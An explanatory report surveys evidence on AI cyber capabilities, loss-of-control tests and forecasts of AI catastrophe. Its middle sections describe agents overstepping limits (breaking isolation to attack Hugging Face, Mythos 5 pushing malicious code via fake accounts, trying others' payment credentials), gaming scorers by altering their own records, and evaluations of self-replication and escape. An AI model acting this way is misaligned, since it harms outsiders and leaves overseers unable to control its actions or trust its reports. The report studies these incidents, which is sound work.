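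The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' performance follows long-term trends rather than showing a sudden jump. It cites a forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark that turned out largely correct. That is evidence of steady progress in programming, but a model whose programming skill is on trend can still be better than the trend predicts at writing exploits.

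In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the best reply to the sceptics, though he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. He argued that if older, cheaper models can find the same flaws, the public should be more worried, because more people have access to those models. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and users face the same problem whichever model found the flaws. Wiblin also thought the absence of a disaster proved little, because safeguards might be working, criminals might be slow to adapt, or victims might not have noticed yet.

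Wiblin withdrew a claim, made in April, that Mythos Preview could break into "almost any computer on Earth". A model that finds a serious flaw in an operating system can't necessarily combine enough flaws to get in, and only the most capable state hackers had ever shown they could break into iPhones remotely.

Wiblin's argument about cheaper models is a good reason to improve defences, but it doesn't support the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Much of the disagreement came from treating several claims as one.

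| Claim about Mythos Preview | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack a whole network without human help | AISI's simulated network | Settled, for small networks with no defenders |
| It is much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Anthropic's Firefox comparison and Epoch AI's index | Settled, though the size of the gain is uncertain |
| It finds serious flaws in important software | The outside review of 1,752 flaws | Settled |
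| It finds many more flaws than earlier models for the same money | A rise in recorded flaws, and the curl case against | Not settled |
| It can break into almost any computer | None that tests it directly | Unsupported, and Wiblin withdrew it |

### Later models and a hardened network

Other models soon overtook Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. This is stronger evidence that models are improving at finding flaws than a rise in the number of flaws organisations report, because the comparison doesn't depend on how many organisations were searching.

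AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research and follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted way in. The models were told to gain control of the research network and had to work out everything else.

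In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve rule out a success rate below about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

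*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first, so the test is weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

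Most of these caveats mean that a real network as well designed as Zero Energy would be harder to attack. But many real networks are less well designed, with old, neglected systems and employees who can be tricked, neither of which Zero Energy had. Zorz reports that a larger budget or human guidance might also have improved the models' results. The test partly answers the question AISI left open in April by showing that models can now defeat strong security settings. It is still unclear how they would do against active defenders.

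The public versions of these models have safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those safeguards do not protect against an open-weight model that later becomes equally capable.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

If AI had already made attackers far more effective, the number of successful attacks should have risen, but for months it didn't rise noticeably. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the same finding in early November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned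 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months.

Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that their tools gave them no new abilities. So the rise supports the claim that AI makes ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, but it is not evidence that criminals are using unknown flaws like those Mythos Preview found. The number of AI-assisted attacks can also rise without an increase in total attacks if existing attackers start using AI.

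One popular statistic suggests a much larger effect, but probably overstates it. IAPS cites data in which the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first confirmed use fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The true time has probably fallen, but if the data group flaws by date of announcement, the recent averages are too low because they leave out flaws that will take longer to exploit. A flaw announced in April 2026, for example, can't yet have taken two years.

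CSIS thinks that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI, because they know enough to correct its mistakes but previously lacked the staff to work quickly. One person used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and, IAPS reports, stole hundreds of millions of records in under two months. According to CSIS, the attacker still directed every stage.

### From a break-in to a collapse

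The Mexican attacker stole an enormous amount of data, but the Mexican state kept working. To bring down a society, attackers would have to stop essential services in many places and keep them from coming back. AISI's ranges test only the beginning of that process. History provides some evidence about the rest.

| Step | What AISI's tests covered | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching industrial controls | Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, with no defenders | Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 |
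| Hitting many targets at once | Each range simulates a single organisation | The NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage |
| Damaging equipment | A simulation can't show whether real machines would break | Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator with remote commands in 2007 |
| Outlasting repairs | The ranges had no response team | Ukrainian crews restored power within about six hours, largely by hand |
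| Defeating backups | The goal in Zero Energy was control of a network, not lasting damage | After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days |

Money would not stop somebody from attacking many targets, since 1,000 runs like those in Zero Energy would cost $168,000 at $168 a run. Staying undetected is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an attacker wants to enter 50 power companies and then strike them all at once, and each company has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder beforehand. The chance that none of them notices is only 8%, and any company that does can warn the others. An attacker could move faster by using a flaw that all 50 share, but then a single fix might protect every company that hadn't yet been attacked.

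Industrial systems are an attractive target because their operators are slow to install fixes. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations that run such systems installed fixes at least once a month, partly because they couldn't halt operations. Project Glasswing also seemed at first to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial equipment. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack would confirm the forecast even if it caused no power cuts, so it would provide little evidence about whether AI could cause collapse.

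How much stays broken depends on the speed of repair as well as the speed of attack. If attackers disable ten sites a day and each takes three days to restore, about 30 will be out of action at any time. If AI lets them disable 100 a day, the number rises to 300. Defenders can reduce it by repairing sites faster and closing the holes that the attackers use. They have to do both, because a restored site with the same hole can fail again. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that took advantage of the progress a different model had made against the same system.

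Physical damage would delay recovery far more than deleted data would. A company can restore a computer from a backup in hours or days, but a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Anyone claiming that a cyberattack could cause a lasting collapse therefore needs evidence that it could destroy equipment at many sites faster than operators could fix it with spare parts and improvised repairs. The Idaho experiment shows that remote commands can break one machine under test conditions, but not that an attacker could do the same to hundreds of differently protected machines.

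Backups can fail too. Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one office, which saved the last copy of some essential data. A more deliberate attacker might have looked for that copy. But a whole society's backups are harder to destroy than one company's, since some of them sit on disconnected tapes and disks.

In a 2018 exercise, the US military's research agency, DARPA, had crews restart a blacked-out grid on Plum Island, New York, while a human team attacked their computers. Testers could repeat an exercise like this with a leading model as the attacker, several linked organisations as targets, and defenders who also have AI. They would measure how many hours of power or water people lost, and whether, by the end, crews were restoring service faster than the model was disrupting it.

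## Testing for loss of control

In the tests of hacking ability, people told the models to attack. Anyone who claims that people could lose control of AI has to prove both that a system could act against its overseers on a scale they couldn't stop or reverse, and that it would do so without being asked. Neither is enough by itself, because a model that ignores every rule but can't finish an hour's work is mostly a nuisance, and one that could run a company alone for a year may never misuse that ability.

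The two probabilities may rise together. Developers train agents to keep going when a task gets difficult, which makes them better at long tasks but may also make them less likely to stop at a limit.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

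P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, though AISI's version requires an 80% success rate.

In a 40-hour horizon, the 40 hours is how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of succeeding at each 40-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

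A model that has to avoid detection throughout a long operation may need to succeed much more than half the time. Its 50% horizon can be far longer than the tasks it can complete with that reliability. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on 40-hour tasks and 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The same curve then gives a 99% success rate only for tasks of about 12 minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

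By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update that included much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

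Two reanalyses help show how far these numbers can be trusted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

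The other reanalysis looked at the human times, which are uncertain because few people attempted each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but barely changed the doubling time. A horizon reported as 40 hours might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. That error is large for a claim about what one model can do, but at the current pace it equals only about four months of progress.

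### Research without a right answer

Evaluators should test AI agents separately on AI research, because agents that do this research may work on the systems that train and monitor later models, and they could make models improve faster than people can check them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Results varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex code that runs finished models.

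If agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their horizon for this work is around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. That gap is too large to ignore, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while a company's tasks often depend on knowledge of its code and lack a clear definition of success. The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret exactly, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

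METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in a heavily redacted study that month, METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Both findings can be true because agents can save researchers a lot of time while people still decide what to study.

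Evading overseers for months is probably more like the untidy research tasks than like METR's self-contained ones, because the overseers would react and the system would get no feedback on whether its plan was working. The shorter horizon may therefore be the better guide to whether a system could do it. Breaking into a computer gives much clearer feedback, which may be one reason models are so good at it.

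### Getting resources and running alone

A system that escaped its developer would also need somewhere to run. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests how well models can get money and computing power, copy a model out of its developer's systems, install the copy elsewhere and keep it running. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models still struggled with identity checks and with making copies last. AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. That conclusion is now more than a year old and, like any finding that models can't do something, needs retesting.

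Anthropic reports a more recent accident during one of its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It failed to get the money but managed without the number. The attempt shows that a model may seek resources when a task seems to require them. It is weak evidence that the model could support itself, because a copy of a leading model needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs, and the hardware's owner would have to either pay for it or not notice the copy running.

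In all these tests, nobody tries to stop the model, so they don't show whether people could regain control. A system that can do a week's work alone may still lose its computers within a minute if someone switches them off. Testers would also have to measure how quickly people notice a problem and how often their response works.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its servers and copied private data.

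Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces it to tasks that had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Many agents given such targets looked for ways to cheat. They could already produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. But OpenAI didn't use a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

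The agents' motive was therefore narrow, but their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. During the main part of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, which may have come from training.

That willingness to join means a single agent can start something much larger. Suppose only 1 agent in 10,000 would ever start something like this. If a company runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does is 86%. If agents can't communicate, that one may misbehave alone, but here one agent's message board drew in hundreds of others. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Tests of single agents can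 therefore underestimate what a group could do.

People regained control slowly. In early July, after agents overloaded an internal system, OpenAI paused some evaluations and wiped the messages that agents had left there. Within about a day of the new runs starting, agents were exchanging messages again. Most of the agents involved in the attack stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of them detected the loss of access and waited. Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

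OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. This limits what we can infer from the attack about products. But about 5% of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, although OpenAI had switched off its hacking safeguards for the test. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

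### Mythos 5 and the software project

AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the open internet, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says they contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

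Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If it attacked only because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulated environment and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

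The replays don't completely rule out a mistake, because the environment really was simulated and Mythos 5 may not have believed what AISI told it. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software on the real internet. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. So the model did respond to whether the victims were real, but it needed far more evidence to stop the attack than a careful person would.

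Anthropic at first attributed its incidents to the model's sincere belief that the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that account and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue. A model's written explanation of its conduct is evidence about its motives, but testers also have to change the circumstances and see whether the conduct changes.

### Ambition, recklessness or too much zeal

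At least three explanations fit some of these facts, and they make different predictions. The agents may have overdone a task that somebody gave them. They may have a general disregard for limits, which would appear in other work too. Or they may have been pursuing power, meaning control over people, money or computers that they would want whatever their task was.

| Reading | What we should see if it is right | What the reports found |
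|---|---|---|
| Overdoing a task | Agents break the limits that stand between them and a result, and stop when the task ends | Agents attacked Hugging Face for clues about scoring, and a leading coordinator lost interest when the attack seemed no use for its task |
| General disregard for limits | Agents also break rules in ordinary work, and clear prohibitions have little effect | Telling Mythos 5 in a replay that its target was real did not lower its attack rate, but Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after hints that it had no permission |
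| Pursuit of power | Agents gather more access than the task needs, keep it afterwards and resist people who try to remove it | Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, and some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to help others cheat |

The reports best support the explanation that agents overdo a task and disregard limits, though some models disregard limits much more than others. The OpenAI agents knew they were breaking the rules, so this was not just a misunderstanding. The evidence that models disregard limits across different kinds of tasks is weaker, because nearly all of it comes from hacking exercises.

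Some of the agents' behavior looked more like a pursuit of power. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal system. At least 20% of those in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. An agent that wanted lasting freedom from its overseers would have good reasons to do both. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about changing records was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents also showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which an agent planning to deceive OpenAI's staff would have wanted to hide first.

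A narrow motive doesn't guarantee limited harm. Access, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that wants only to pass a test could still try to acquire them. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget also has no natural stopping point. Whether an agent is only overdoing its task or wants power matters most when people intervene. If its overseers cancel the task, the first kind of agent will probably stop, while the second will probably still resist.

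Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a task it can easily complete, leaving unneeded passwords within reach, and seeing whether it takes them. They could cancel the task halfway and check whether the agent gives up its access. They could also vary whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching. If the agent took the passwords and kept them after the cancellation, but only when it thought no one was watching, that would be strong evidence that it was pursuing power, because neither of the other explanations predicts all three results.

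Neither investigation is conclusive. The OpenAI investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They say it made errors and could have misled them, especially as copies of the same model had joined the attack. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, which should provide a check on the company's account of its own models.

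### Do the tests create the behaviour?

Sceptics argue that such results reflect the set-up more than the AI. The testers told the agents to hack, switched off their safeguards, and in OpenAI's case gave many of them impossible tasks and days to work on them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

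The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That leaves one such run among the 79 that used other models. Some of those models may have been less capable, and so less likely to get far enough to attack anyone. But if the set-up alone produced the behaviour, we would expect a smaller difference than 21% against about 1%.

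The other reply is that nobody planned these attacks. OpenAI and AISI wanted to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would attack outsiders. In four further incidents at Anthropic, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, however, it usually kept attacking. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

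These cases are evidence against the charge that researchers wrote a script for the models to follow, but not against Newport's narrower objection that agents in hacking exercises may behave unlike agents doing ordinary work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number makes the record look better than it is, since most of those agents probably never had a chance to reach outsiders. To estimate how often agents break limits, a company would need to count the runs in which they could have done so.

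Artificial tests can exaggerate a danger, as sceptics say, but they can also miss one. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no permitted solution. Accidents like these could also happen in ordinary work, because employers set impossible tasks and misconfigure networks.

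Newer models do better on tests modelled on the incidents. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger improvement. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many trials.

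XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models improved because they learned to behave or because they learned to recognise tests. Anthropic suspects that better training helped, while AISI noticed that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

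Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring harmful actions that a model takes after writing that it is in a simulation, and the incidents support this advice. Mythos 5 also wrote this while it was attacking real systems, so testers can learn very little from the statement about what a model would do to real people.

### When the test itself is dangerous

AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and some safeguards off to see what the models could really do. Those choices also put people at risk who had not agreed to take part, including the software maintainer, who had to deal with fake accounts created during a government test.

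AISI paused some of its testing after the incident. In October 2026 it described extensive work to better isolate, secure and monitor its tests. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. These changes were necessary, but testers can't learn whether an agent would attack a stranger if it has no connection, and a closed network gives the agent one more clue that nobody real is there.

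Testers can safely recover some of the realism by building copies of websites, paying volunteers to play the maintainers, or replaying a real incident from just before it went wrong. They can also search the records of ordinary work, where the conditions are real but the harm may already have happened. None of these methods fully replaces a live test, especially when the behaviour is rare. Testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 1 run out of 1,000. On the open internet, those runs would produce about three real attacks on average. On a closed network the attacks would hurt nobody, but a model that recognised the network as fake might behave differently.

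## Going from tested steps to a probability of collapse

Tests can measure some of the steps towards a collapse. For example, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. But no test can measure how often such an attack would spread around the world, or how often the survivors would fail to rebuild. Anyone who wants a probability of collapse has to judge those steps for themselves, and published estimates of an AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to 99.99%.

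### Personal estimates and surveys

AI researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe a "p(doom)", and Axios listed several in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

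We can ask which event a guess like this covers and by when, even though we can't check it against the outcome in time to use it. Hubinger's estimate is unusually clear, since it gives a chance of over 10% that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly objects that no data support the figure, but describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030, which is a much stronger claim. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by 2036 would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

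Surveys collect many people's guesses instead of relying on one person's. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. The share may also depend on who answers. If 30% of researchers are worried and they are twice as likely as the others to respond, they will make up 46% of the responses.

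A survey about policy can't supply a probability of collapse. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view while putting the risk of collapse at 1%, or because they worry about entirely different harms.

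In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more, assuming no new safeguards. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

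One check is to combine the answers. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The combined chance could be far lower because the risks in the study overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. But the combined chance can't be lower than 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

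### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading each other.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Few people changed their minds. The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

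Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were 12% for the AI experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Dividing the extinction figures by these medians gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These results are only rough because the medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about whether it would kill everyone.

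Part of the gap may come from who participated. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a later project, the institute brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group gave a median chance of 32% that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. Much of their disagreement came from broader differences in worldview.

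The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel. In May and June 2026, it asked for separate forecasts under slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert forecast a 2% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 under slow progress and a 10% chance under rapid progress. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

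The estimates in the table have little in common. One is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate, which he meant only as a rough order of magnitude.

| Whose estimate | Probability | What would have to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", which Axios doesn't define for this estimate | No date given |
| Experts in the Delphi study | 21.5% | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 |
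| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 |
| Ord | 10% | AI causes extinction or permanently destroys humanity's potential | About 2120 |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | 2% to 10%, depending on progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 |

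None of these figures is the probability that civilization will collapse. A disaster could kill 10% of humanity without causing a collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, and European society recovered. Civilization could also collapse with far more than 5,000 survivors. Someone who expects AI to take control but keep people alive could assign a high probability to permanent disempowerment and a very low one to extinction.

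### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

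Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecasts. But the institute found no significant link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38%.

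The mistakes about AI progress are still a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate. We can estimate by how much from the 2026 panel, whose experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress would. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, which is much closer to the experts' figure. But that correction is probably too large, because the superforecasters must already have given rapid progress some weight.

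### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates. They ask how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic.

Most risk estimates rely on past cases. A car insurer, for example, can look up how often similar drivers have crashed. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

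A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on technical progress and political decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves the forecaster's track record. Someone good at predicting elections may have no special skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

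Those huge numbers depend on the choice of questions, since only 1% of the events in the example have a true probability below 1%. Testers could instead ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is some evidence of overestimation, because if the forecasts were correct, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Testers can therefore detect the bias, but it is much harder to show that someone who judges rare storms or bank failures well can also judge AI.

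Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk and found that probability calculations were very common. They argue that numbers give an impression of objectivity that careful description does not.

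### Why people still need rough probabilities

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid the question. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. Those engineers didn't have large trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use imprecise probabilities based on expert judgement. A government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the risk is below the action threshold, even if it never estimates that risk.

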